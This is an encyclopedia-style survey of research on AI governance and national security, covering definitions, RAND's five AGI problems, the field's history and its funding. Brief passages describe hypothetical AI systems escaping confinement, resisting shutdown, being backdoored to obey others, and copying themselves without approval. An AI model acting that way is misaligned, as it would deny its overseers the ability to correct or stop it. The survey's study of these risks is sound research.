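# Research on the Governance and Security Implications of Advanced AI

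## What the field studies

Research on the governance and security implications of advanced AI is the study of how the most capable existing AI systems, and the stronger ones likely to follow, affect the security of states and people, and what governments, companies and international bodies should do about it. The field took shape in the mid-2010s and draws on international relations, computer science, law and economics. Its researchers work at universities, think tanks, government institutes and AI companies.

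The term "AI governance" has a descriptive and a normative sense, and writers often shift between them. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist whose 2018 research agenda set out many of the field's questions, distinguishes the two in *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of an Oxford handbook. The descriptive sense covers the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, such as export rules for chips or a custom among researchers of holding back dangerous results. The normative sense is the aspiration that these lead to effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate and adaptive decisions. A country with a badly drafted, unenforced AI law has AI governance in the descriptive sense but very little in the normative sense. Dafoe had drawn the same distinction in the slides for a 2019 talk, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, but his list of the qualities of good decisions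 did not yet include "safe".

The focus on security makes this field narrower than AI governance as a whole. Checking whether a loan algorithm treats applicants fairly is AI governance work, but a security researcher usually starts by considering an adversary.

### Three things called security

People can use AI to do harm, which most of the field calls misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, calls it malicious use. Its examples include scams, blackmail, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons.

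People can also harm AI systems. A spy could copy a model, or a saboteur could slip hidden code into its training so that the model later obeys someone else. By the "security" of an AI system, engineers normally mean its resilience to attack, interference and leaks.

The field also studies relations between states, which can worsen even if nobody misuses or steals anything. Two governments may each have a secure model that works as intended and still grow more afraid of each other. Dafoe traces this to the security dilemma, an old idea in international relations: no authority stands above the great powers, so each arms for its own safety and makes the others feel less safe.

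The three overlap. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) raises the possibility that a state which fears a rival's AI may sabotage or attack the rival's data centres, which would harm an AI system for reasons of power politics. They are still worth distinguishing, because works with "AI safety" or "security" in the title often cover only some of them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) leaves out military uses, though it calls them an important part of the subject. Bengio and colleagues do not devote a chapter to war between states.

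Loss of control doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. It occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it, so there may be no human adversary. Bengio and colleagues classify it as a malfunction and reserve the term for cases with no clear path to regaining control. Security researchers still study it because a state would have to respond to such a system much as it responds to an attacker.

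### Terms the research relies on

A trained AI model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts step by step, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Compute is the chips and computing time needed to train and run a model. Stealing a model is attractive because it avoids the compute needed to invent and train one, which Dafoe notes is often orders of magnitude more than the compute needed to run a single copy.

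A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but this definition is hard to write into law. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) collects rival definitions. Some compare a model's capability with that of today's best models, some also require that the model could be dangerous, and governments tend to count the operations used in training. The survey also records the view that "frontier AI" is hype that draws attention from actual harms to hypothetical ones. Counting operations gives lawmakers a definite threshold, but frontier models can fall below it. California's 2025 law on frontier models set its threshold at 10^26 operations, and in December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that the company had trained most of the year's Claude models with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology outlet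 机器之心 reported the disclosure in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Other measures also have gaps. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal but pointed out that this loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A developer could therefore make a system more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

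Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is even harder to define. Roughly, it means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, but papers differ on which people to use for comparison. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses the most competent humans. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, in a proposal discussed in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). A system could easily meet the second standard and still fall short of the first. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects "human-level" as a definition altogether, arguing that human abilities vary with schooling, culture and tools, and that there is no agreed list of tasks on which to compare them.

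Researchers also disagree about evidence. The AI researcher François Chollet argued that test scores measure skill, which a developer can raise with enough training data, and that skill need not imply general reasoning. Those who define AGI have their own interests, and according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each use a definition fitted to the company's own roadmap. Some think AI has already passed the threshold. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites a suggestion by Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, that today's commercial models may amount to a kind of AGI, since Claude codes about as well as the company's top engineers.

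The dispute over how to define general intelligence matters less for security when the question is about a particular capability. Testers can find out whether a model can break into a power company's network without settling the definition. The dispute becomes serious when a treaty or a threat depends on the term, because two governments could then disagree in good faith about whether one of them had crossed the threshold. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call that threshold "potentially unknowable" but still plan for the possibility of AGI.

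The remaining terms come from the study of war. Deterrence means preventing an action by making the actor expect to lose more than it would gain. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, applies the idea to attacks on AI projects. A state can deter by denial, which means hardening or hiding its data centres so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed, or by punishment, which means threatening to retaliate. Punishment requires the state to identify the attacker, which it may not be able to do after sabotage or a cyberattack.

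Strategic stability is a condition in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first or to race for arms. Between nuclear powers, it rests on each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how AI might weaken that ability: autonomous weapons could disable command posts before anyone reacts, and AI-run intelligence could locate missiles and submarines that now depend on hiding. The political scientist James Fearon, in the essay collection, doubts that such an attack would work, because the defender can deploy decoys, move forces at random and cut systems off from networks, while the attacker cannot rehearse under real conditions. The point about rehearsal is strong because even an attacker that destroyed 95 of 100 warheads could be hit by the remaining five.

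The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend, given the technology both sides have. AI can shift it toward either side. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and the outcome depends largely on whether defenders can fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them.

### A technology that states did not build

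Security studies developed around weapons that governments ordered, paid for and kept under guard. An analyst of nuclear forces could expect to count a country's missiles. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI cannot be counted this way, and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. They add that scholars of international relations have mostly studied "narrow" AI, systems confined to one domain, and have examined more general AI comparatively little.

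Dafoe classes AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that serves as an input to many activities and makes further inventions possible, as steam and electricity did. The civilian and military uses of such a technology are hard to separate. The same model can draft a contract and look for vulnerabilities in a foreign network. Dafoe and Waqar Zaidi have compared AI with nuclear technology on several counts and found AI harder to control on each. Its civilian value is far greater, so a ban would sacrifice more. Know-how and equipment are spread more widely, the risks are harder to see, and outsiders can detect a nuclear test much more easily than the deployment of a cyberweapon. Zaidi and Dafoe also point to what they call the strategic gradient. Once a country can reliably retaliate with thermonuclear weapons, its 300th warhead adds little. Each new generation of AI may add a great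 deal, so countries continue to have an incentive to race.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the essay collection, argue that verifying a treaty limit on AI would require giving inspectors access to both military and commercial secrets, which few governments would grant. Chips offer some hope for verification because they are among the few physical components of AI, though Dafoe cautions that they too have both military and commercial uses.

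Private ownership creates another difficulty, because the state may learn of advances late. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Jim Mitre asked what Washington would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top one percent of humans. In the recorded version, he remarks that officials must work to understand the technology partly because the government is not developing it. A defence ministry knows roughly what its contractors are building but lacks that knowledge about a company that sells subscriptions to the public.

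### RAND's five problems

Mitre's testimony summarises a paper that he and Joel Predd published in February 2025 at RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation that also runs exercises about AGI crises. Their list gives an adequate overview of what the security side of the field works on.

The list begins with "wonder weapons", capabilities that appear suddenly and decide a conflict. Mitre's example is a system so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses that one cyberattack leaves the victim unable to retaliate in kind. This would be a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain for whoever develops such a system first.

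National power may also shift more slowly, through many changes at once. In that case, the winner could be the country that adopts AI best, which need not be the country that invents it. Mitre bases this argument on the history of military innovation. The contest between hiding and finding is one example. If AI made submarines easy to track, navies that had spent heavily on stealth would lose much of their investment, and the countries that deployed the new tracking methods fastest would gain. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the worry that a country ahead in AI can use it to build better AI, extending its lead until others cannot catch up while that growth lasts.

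The third problem is that AI could help non-experts cause destruction. An AI system acting as a "malicious mentor" could guide an amateur through writing destructive malware, explaining each step. Mitre concedes that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is far from being able to build one, but thinks the practical barriers are falling too as AI systems begin to carry out tasks themselves. Fearon considers this spread of destructive power to individuals and small groups a greater danger than war between the great powers.

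Fourth, AI systems might behave as independent agents. Mitre imagines a system with advanced programming skill that escapes confinement, operates across the internet, and resists being switched off because shutdown would keep it from its objective.

Finally, the field studies the instability of the AI race itself, in which belief can matter as much as fact. A government that wrongly concludes a rival's laboratory is weeks away from a decisive weapon may strike the laboratory and start a war.

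Mitre warned that progress on one of these problems may undermine progress on others, according to a summary of his talk for a US defence audience (SMA, 2025). For example, a government that fears a rival's wonder weapon will understandably speed up work in its own laboratories. This gives the rival the same reason to hurry and leaves everyone less time to check whether their systems obey instructions. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in his essay that commercial competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. RAND researchers who modelled the race found that incentives will keep favouring speed until states devise ways to coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the risks.

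Keeping the strongest models from the public would make it harder for amateurs to build weapons, but it would also reserve the models' benefits for the few states and firms with access, shifting power to them. Secrecy involves a similar trade-off, because hidden data centres are harder to sabotage but leave rivals guessing at what they contain.

Researchers disagree about whether speed makes the race to AGI safer or more dangerous. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when nobody knows what anyone else has, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage sees the speed itself as the danger. Kreps's argument depends heavily on openness, but competitors have obvious reasons to keep their work secret.

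Mitre and Predd's five problems do not list the theft of model weights separately, although it could give a wonder weapon or a malicious mentor to someone new. The larger gap is domestic risk. Mitre and Predd address the US government, and the dangers they describe come from rival states, amateurs and machines. Dafoe's list of risks begins with inequality, social upheaval and authoritarian rule. Ubiquitous surveillance, better lie detection and automated manipulation could make a dictatorship much harder to overthrow. A government may also come to need its citizens less if AI replaces much of their labour. In Dafoe's starkest example, a ruler wants a crowd of civilians shot. At present the ruler must give the order through officers, who might refuse, but autonomous weapons would remove the need for those officers.

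## How the field formed, 2014 to 2026

Dafoe's example of soldiers who can no longer refuse an order concerns both autonomous weapons and the long-term future of government, which different people studied in 2014. Arms-control scholars followed the talks on autonomous weapons that governments opened that year in Geneva. Philosophers and a few scientists at Oxford and Cambridge worked on existential risks, meaning dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Washington think tanks wrote about drones, cyberattacks and the military balance with China, but seldom about machines smarter than people. Machine-learning researchers built the systems and published most of their work openly, but few worked on safety.

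The field formed as members of these four groups began to read, hire and write with one another.

### A philosopher's question

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He asked what would happen once machines exceeded people in general intelligence, and whether anyone could still control the result. Part of his argument is that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it, which he called optimisation power, divided by its resistance to improvement, which he called recalcitrance. If the system becomes good enough to supply most of the effort itself, and resistance doesn't rise as fast as the effort, its growth accelerates.

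The future balance of power depends on this ratio, which nobody in 2014 knew how to measure. If the jump to superintelligence takes days or weeks, one project may complete it before any rival has begun. That project could then gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world. If the jump takes decades, several projects will probably make it in parallel, and governments will have time to react.

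Most of Bostrom's proposals concern design, such as limiting what a system can do or giving it goals that people would endorse. On policy, he recommended slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, and urged projects to collaborate so that they would not skimp on safety in a race. These were principles for the world at large, with few specific measures that an official could adopt.

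The book mattered more for the people it brought into the field. In an interview by Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe said it had a huge effect on awareness of the dangers. He gave similar weight to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. AI researchers reacted first. Dafoe retold a story about a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, where a doctoral student and supervisor ran into each other, neither having known the other cared about AI safety. By the next big meeting, at Asilomar in California in 2017, safety had research agendas and support from leading laboratories. Several people there remarked that "AI strategy", as insiders then called governance research, was where safety had been two years earlier. Dafoe attributed the lag to social scientists and policymakers being further from the technology.

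Bostrom founded the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Center in 2015. According to Creighton in *Governing AI* (2018), its main research programme became the Governance of AI Program, which Bostrom and Dafoe directed together.

### Washington's route

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, asked Harvard's Belfer Center for a study of AI and national security, which Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan wrote. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017) examines how AI would affect military power and what the United States should do about it. It draws lessons from nuclear weapons, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology, four earlier technologies that had transformed warfare. It proposes that policy should preserve American technological leadership, support peaceful and commercial use, and reduce the risk of catastrophe. Preserving leadership can conflict with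 reducing risk, and much of the later work on AI races is about that conflict.

Allen was by then a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A press account on the CNAS site (2017) reported Allen and Chan's conclusion that AI's effect on war and international relations could rival that of nuclear weapons. An official could accept this comparison without holding any view about superintelligence, though Allen and Chan also raised that subject. The Washington Times (2017) highlighted their warning that superintelligent systems pose a "potentially existential threat to humanity", a hypothesis they called speculative but plausible.

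Their timing was lucky. The press account is dated 19 July 2017, one day before the Chinese government released a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Less than two months later, Vladimir Putin spoke publicly about Russia's ambitions. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) described both events for members of Congress. Analysts often quoted Putin. CNAS (2018), for example, cited his line that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world".

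Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that Putin had been speaking off the cuff, at a televised event where students presented science projects, and had added that Russia would share its AI with the world. That second remark got far less attention. Dafoe worried that a race can begin merely because one side believes the other is racing. China's plan contains some of the same reasoning. *The Future of Destruction*, published by HDIAC, a US Defense Department information centre, quotes a passage in which Chinese planners observed that the major developed countries were already treating AI as a strategy for competitiveness and national security. American analysts then cited the Chinese plan as a reason for the United States to act.

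In spring 2018 the Congressional Research Service reported that only a few analysts expected AI to have minimal effect on combat, while more expected at least an evolutionary change and perhaps a revolutionary one. CNAS began a series on AI and international security. One report in the series, *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), likened AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a particular weapon, which is close to Dafoe's view of AI as a general-purpose technology.

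### Twenty-six authors

In February 2017 a workshop at Oxford brought together specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) presented the findings a year later, along with follow-up research. Its author list gives a fair picture of the field at the time. Seven of the 26 authors had posts at FHI and four at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Three came from OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Allen and Paul Scharre, a specialist in autonomous weapons, came from CNAS. Two authors worked for Endgame, a computer security company, and one for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

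The 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* examined how to forecast, prevent and mitigate deliberate harm with AI, and considered only technology that existed or looked plausible within five years. Much of its reasoning is about the labour an attack requires. Sending one crude email to a million people takes a fraudster little effort but seldom works. Researching a single victim and writing a convincing message works better but takes hours. Software that does the research and the writing removes this trade-off, so more people can attack more targets. The report applied this kind of reasoning to digital, physical and political security, with examples ranging from automated hacking to swarms of tiny drones and the analysis of mass surveillance data. It also predicted that attacks would become better targeted and harder to trace.

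Their four recommendations were mild. They said that policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, and that AI researchers should take seriously that their work is dual-use, meaning it can be used for harmful as well as peaceful purposes. They also said that the field should borrow good practices from areas such as computer security, and that the discussion should include more kinds of people.

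Brundage and colleagues made a more contentious proposal for further research, suggesting that AI researchers reconsider their habit of publishing openly. The options they listed included assessing risks before publication and licensing access through a central body. A year later, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing concerns about misuse. Whether to release a model has been an unsettled question for developers ever since.

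Brundage and colleagues did not cover competition that lowers safety standards or conflicts that escalate because autonomous weapons act too quickly, although they called both urgent. They also excluded from their main scope AI that outperforms people at everything. This narrow scope probably helped a computer scientist from a digital rights group, a drone specialist and a philosopher of existential risk agree on a document about the next five years. They would have struggled to agree on one about superintelligence.

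### Dafoe's map of the questions

*AI Governance: A Research Agenda* centres on the excluded subjects. Dafoe published it in August 2018 after circulating a first draft the year before. He asked readers to imagine that, a year from now, a leading laboratory concludes that a big push would give it superhuman abilities in strategic domains within 6 to 24 months. These domains might include cyber operations, persuasion or AI research. Nobody would know which abilities would come first or how to build them safely. For Dafoe, the AI governance problem is preparing for that moment and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

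The agenda divides the work into three clusters, which Dafoe explains by comparing them to building a city. The "technical landscape" covers what AI could do, how soon, and how hard it would be to make it safe, which corresponds to the price and strength of steel. "AI politics" covers the aims of companies, governments, publics and researchers, and how their rivalry could hurt all of them, much as developers, residents and businesses may fight over a site. "AI ideal governance" covers the institutions people would build if they could cooperate, which corresponds to the city's master plan.

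Most serious questions involve all three. For example, whether an outsider can tell that an AI system is safe is a technical question, but rival governments need the answer before they can verify an agreement, and anyone designing an inspection agency needs it to decide what powers the inspectors should have.

Dafoe named four sources of catastrophe. Dictatorships could become entrenched, great powers could stumble or be tempted into war, and superhuman systems could have goals that do not match human values. The fourth is slower and less familiar. Competition might force everyone to keep sacrificing what they care about to avoid falling behind. Dafoe treated all four as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them, including people in other countries and later generations. Ordinary markets handle such harms badly, so he emphasized institutions.

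The agenda proposed no policy and did not rank its questions. Dafoe advised researchers to choose among them by importance, tractability, neglect and their own strengths. He concentrated on extreme risks because he was writing for people who already gave them priority. Many of these people were in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. This focus is a limitation, because an agenda that begins from catastrophe attracts people who already expect one, and they may be slow to notice evidence that it is unlikely.

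Its most lasting effect may have been on vocabulary. In a Stanford talk in January 2018, announced as CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), Dafoe used "AI governance" both for the whole problem and for the third cluster. By August the cluster was called "ideal governance", so "AI governance" could be used for the field alone. Jade Leung, a researcher in the Oxford group, told Creighton that summer that it still had no sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term. In its 2018 annual report, the group, by then called the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), described the field as in its infancy and said its own core team had five full-time researchers.

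### New institutions and the loss of an old one

Officials wanted advice sooner than that. Jason Matheny, who had headed IARPA when it asked for the Belfer study, became founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in early 2019, with a $55 million grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Matheny said in Georgetown's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* that demand for policy analysis of AI had grown much faster than supply. His first recruits included a chief judge of the US military's appeals court, a director of cyber policy from the Pentagon, a senior CIA analyst, and staff from DeepMind and OpenAI.

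CSET's agenda reflected what a government customer wanted. One stream of work measured countries' AI capabilities through their investment, publications, data and hardware. Another tracked talent and knowledge, including how to protect information from theft, and a third examined how AI might affect technologies such as cyber weapons. Analysts could start most of this work immediately with existing data, which was true of few of Dafoe's questions.

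Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Matheny was one of the commissioners. In its final report in March 2021, the commission urged the government to be ready by 2025 to defend and compete in an age of AI. It dissolved later that year, leaving the permanent work to think tanks and agencies.

The field's first home, FHI at Oxford, could not hire or raise money after the Faculty of Philosophy imposed a freeze in 2020. DeepMind offered Dafoe a senior role in 2021, and the university would not allow a dual appointment, as GovAI explained when it announced that it would become an independent nonprofit. The faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew FHI's remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024 after 19 years.

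Accounts of why this happened come mainly from the institute's side. In its parting statement, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds", according to Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Sandberg (2024), a long-serving member, warns that his history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, is neither unbiased nor complete. He also admits some fault, concluding that the institute may have needed to put more effort into university politics and its relationship with the faculty, as summarized in The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*.

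The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) harmed the field less than it would have in 2015. FHI could fairly claim in its statement that AI companies, government agencies and specialised centres now pursue topics that had once depended on a single philosophy department. But many of these organisations have to satisfy clients or ministers, or support a product, while FHI could work for years on questions nobody had commissioned.

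RAND became one of the main successors. Matheny became its president in 2022, and it now has two centres in the field. The Center on AI, Security, and Technology works on problems such as protecting AI models from theft. The *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, according to its page, prepares decision-makers for AGI's effects on national security and has run hundreds of simulated crises with officials, executives and academics.

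### Why AGI moved to the centre

In Georgetown University's 2019 *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, Matheny said people should worry about how brittle AI systems were, since someone with undergraduate training in computer science could break or fool most of them. He said such primitive systems would not lead to Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, and compared them instead to Flubber, the unruly rubber in a Disney comedy.

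This was a sensible description of the technology at the time. Even researchers who took AGI seriously treated it as remote. In a survey Dafoe cited in 2018, AI researchers gave roughly a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform people at all tasks within ten years.

The most important change by 2025 was in the technology. A single large language model could write code, translate and answer questions about chemistry, so testers could now examine generality. Matheny's 2019 description no longer fits systems that, according to Anthropic's president, code about as well as the company's best engineers. The companies' ambitions had also become harder to dismiss. Leung had argued in 2018 that private firms were the only prominent actors openly aiming at AGI, and six years later those firms led the industry.

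Politicians then took up the idea. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to build AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Security analysts have to respond to such a proposal even if they doubt that AGI is near, because the programme itself could provoke China. RAND published Mitre and Predd's paper on five national security problems posed by AGI in February 2025, and *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Schmidt co-wrote, followed in March. By the end of the year, established scholars of war such as Fearon had joined the debate in essays edited by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues.

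A more sceptical explanation, that researchers followed fashion, is probably partly right. "AGI" attracts attention and money, and companies have reasons to advertise that they are close to it. This may explain why centres put the term in their names, but it doesn't explain the change in what they study. Once systems could do some autonomous hacking or help to build their successors, research on those abilities would be needed whatever it was called.

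The RAND centre says it wants to find common analytic ground by moving past disagreements over definitions and studying real-world implications. This lets people with different forecasts take part in the same exercise, though they may leave it with different ideas of what they were preparing for.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US nonprofit, illustrates both the extent and the limits of the change. On 10 September 2026, IST announced two centres, neither named after AI (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The Center for Advancing Cybersecurity covers ransomware, school networks and the protection of hospitals and other vital services. The Perry-Shultz Center, named after former defence secretary William Perry and former secretary of state George Shultz, aims to make technology a force for stability (Institute for Security and Technology, *Perry-Shultz Center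 for Technology & Strategic Stability*). Its projects cover the use of AI in nuclear command systems and a resilient communications network meant to prevent conflicts from starting or escalating.

IST advises schools on ransomware and has a separate AI portfolio. One project in the portfolio covers the enforcement of export controls on chips. Another, under way in 2026, looks for ways for people to oversee recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Bostrom discussed this process in 2014 in a chapter on the "intelligence explosion".

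### Outside the United States and Britain

Some early work came from outside Britain and the United States. Two months before Allen and Chan, De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense*, examined what AI means for small and medium-sized military powers. They worked at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, in a programme that the Dutch defence ministry helped to fund. Their question differs from the American one because the Netherlands cannot hope to lead in AI. Its planners have to ask what to buy, whom to rely on and how to stay useful to allies. Most governments are in that position, yet far more of the literature concerns the leading countries.

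The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute published three volumes on AI and nuclear risk in 2019 and 2020, one each on the Euro-Atlantic region, East Asia and South Asia, with authors from those regions. People also moved between the groups. GovAI's 2018 annual report lists Matthijs Maas, one of the Hague authors, as a contributor, and records that another associate, Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, joined a German government delegation on AI to China.

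For years, English-speaking researchers relied on a few translators to learn about China. Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, which the Oxford group published in March 2018, compared Beijing's plan with earlier Chinese technology plans and built an index of national AI potential. Ding also began a weekly newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI, which corrected a habit of treating one government plan as the opinion of a whole country.

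Chinese researchers have since taken part directly. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began an unofficial dialogue with American experts on military AI in 2019. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval. Chinese security research on AI remains less visible abroad than American work, partly because of language and partly because scholars close to the Chinese military have little freedom to publish their views on its weaknesses.

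### Is it a discipline?

A discipline normally has agreed terms, a literature that newcomers can find, journals whose referees know the subject, and a recognised way to train. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review published by the Institute for Law & AI in 2023, reported that the field's research programmes were unclear both to people working in it and to outsiders.

The review sorts the work by purpose. Some research clarifies the problem, for instance by estimating when advanced AI will arrive or by studying how governments handled earlier technologies. Some identifies options, meaning who could act and what powers they have. The rest argues for particular policies, such as licensing or a new international body. The review found the literature on the problem better organised than the literature on concrete proposals. In 2023, the field could have given a government a good account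 of the danger but less help with drafting a law.

Inconsistent terminology was a clear weakness. The review lists a dozen names for the systems it discusses, from "strong AI" and "human-level AI" to "highly capable foundation models". These terms are not synonyms, so two papers can appear to disagree about a risk when they are about different systems. The review's definition of the field is also unusual for an academic subject, because it covers both the study and the "shaping" of governance. Economists may advise central banks, but few people would define economics as including that advice. Because the field's definition includes trying to influence events, findings that support a campaign call for extra care.

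The most serious problem was access. The review estimated that it captured at best about 70 percent of the research on many of its questions, partly because a significant share of key work was unpublished. Researchers can have good reasons to withhold a paper, for example if it describes a method of attack that others might copy. But outsiders cannot check unpublished work, and newcomers can learn what insiders think only by joining an organisation that employs them.

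The field has made uneven progress since 2023. It now has a recurring public assessment by a large panel of experts, the *International AI Safety Report*. Mitre and Predd's list offers a common starting point for work on security. Definitions are no more settled, as the rival accounts of AGI show, but researchers have become better at working without agreed ones.

The field has no central journal. GovAI lists publications in *International Organization*, a leading journal of international relations, in *Science*, and at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. One advantage is that experts on war can referee arguments about war. But when a paper combines a claim about deterrence with a claim about model training, editors may not find a referee competent to judge both.

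Teaching began informally. In 2018 Remco Zwetsloot, at Oxford, wrote a syllabus on AI and international security with separate advice for computer scientists, political scientists and complete beginners. Dafoe warned that year that getting up to speed could take several months, and told Wiblin and Harris that the community was struggling to build a career pipeline. Universities now offer more teaching, usually as part of broader programs. Carnegie Mellon's institute for strategy and technology is also the university's home for political science. Marcellus (2026), in *CMIST's Continued Growth*, reports that one of the institute's new lecturers is a RAND operations researcher who teaches policy analysis.

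The nearest precedent is arms control around 1960, when physicists, economists and political scientists built a field around nuclear weapons before universities had a department for it. Arms control never became a separate discipline, but it produced ideas that governments used. AI governance is at a similar stage. It has employers and shared questions but no standard training. Some of the training comes in mid-career. The Institute for Security and Technology introduced the first class of 26 in its course on AI and nuclear policy in April 2026, and its *Call for Applications* (2026) invites candidates for the next class until 8 January 2027.

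## Who pays for the research

University departments can usually count on a budget from their university, but AI governance has few departments, and even a centre inside a university may have to raise its own money. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown, relies on sponsors outside the university, according to *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, an article in the student newspaper The Hoya. Independent think tanks have no university to support them. The field's research topics therefore depend partly on who will fund them, and the conditions on the money can matter as much as the amount.

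### What each kind of money lets a sponsor decide

With an unrestricted gift, the donor chooses the recipient and the sum, and the recipient decides the rest. Think tanks like such gifts because they can spend them on problems that nobody foresaw when the donor wrote the cheque. CSIS's *Our Donors*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, mentions the flexibility that a mixture of unrestricted, project and endowment money provides. (A recipient invests an endowment gift and normally spends only the return.)

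Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND came with the unusual condition that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, would decide how to spend them. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation*, the record of a $5.5 million gift in April 2023, cites Matheny's earlier work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House. Matheny put the money into a training programme in technology policy and a research fund on emerging technology and security.

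A general-support grant is also unrestricted, but the sponsor first assesses the whole organisation. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, holds these applications to a higher standard than project applications. According to its *Request for Proposals*, it expects an organisation's future plans to stay close to its past successes, and advises anyone who wants to do something different to apply for a project grant. General support therefore tends to go to organisations that are unlikely to surprise the sponsor. Dewey Murdick, CSET's director in 2021, said in a CSET announcement that this kind of funding let researchers pursue the most important topics "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables".

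A project grant pays for a particular piece of work. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security* describes a grant of $101,187 over 18 months for a working group of experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe. Their task was to find confidence-building measures for military AI, which are steps that make states less likely to misread each other and fight. If the group had decided that another subject was more urgent, it would have had to ask the sponsor before switching.

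In an open call for proposals, the sponsor sets the scope and outside applicants propose the research questions. This can bring in ideas the sponsor would never have had. The sponsor keeps control by wording the call and choosing which proposals to fund.

Government contracts usually give researchers the least control over their work. The client chooses the question, often sets a deadline to fit its own decisions, and may keep the answer secret. RAND gets most of its income from such contracts. *How We're Funded* says that RAND needs philanthropy to study questions that may be "too big, too complex, or too new" for its clients.

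A company that pays its own researchers can supply evidence that no outside sponsor could buy. For example, the pretraining-loss figures that Anthropic published for its own models in December 2026 came from measurements that only its staff could have made. But the company also makes all the decisions about the research, so outsiders see only what it chooses to release.

### One grant from application to publication

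In April 2026, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and the Hoover Institution's Technology Policy Accelerator invited Stanford scholars to propose research on AI and geopolitics. Hoover is a policy research centre on the Stanford campus. Stanford HAI's *Call for HAI-Hoover TPA Seed Grants on AI and Geopolitics* required each team to have one leader from a technical field and one from the social sciences or humanities, and to apply by 1 May.

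Teams applying for funding had at most three pages to explain their question, their research design, why the answer would matter for policy, who would do the work and what it would cost. They also had to write an ethics statement. The sponsors offered up to $25,000 for small projects and up to $100,000 for larger ones, and preferred work that a team could finish in nine to twelve months.

The funders promised decisions by 1 July, and the three winners were announced on 10 August. According to the Hoover Institution, they were chosen from many submissions. Stanford HAI's *New Stanford Grants Tackle AI's Impact on Global Security and Geopolitics* (2026) reports that each received $100,000.

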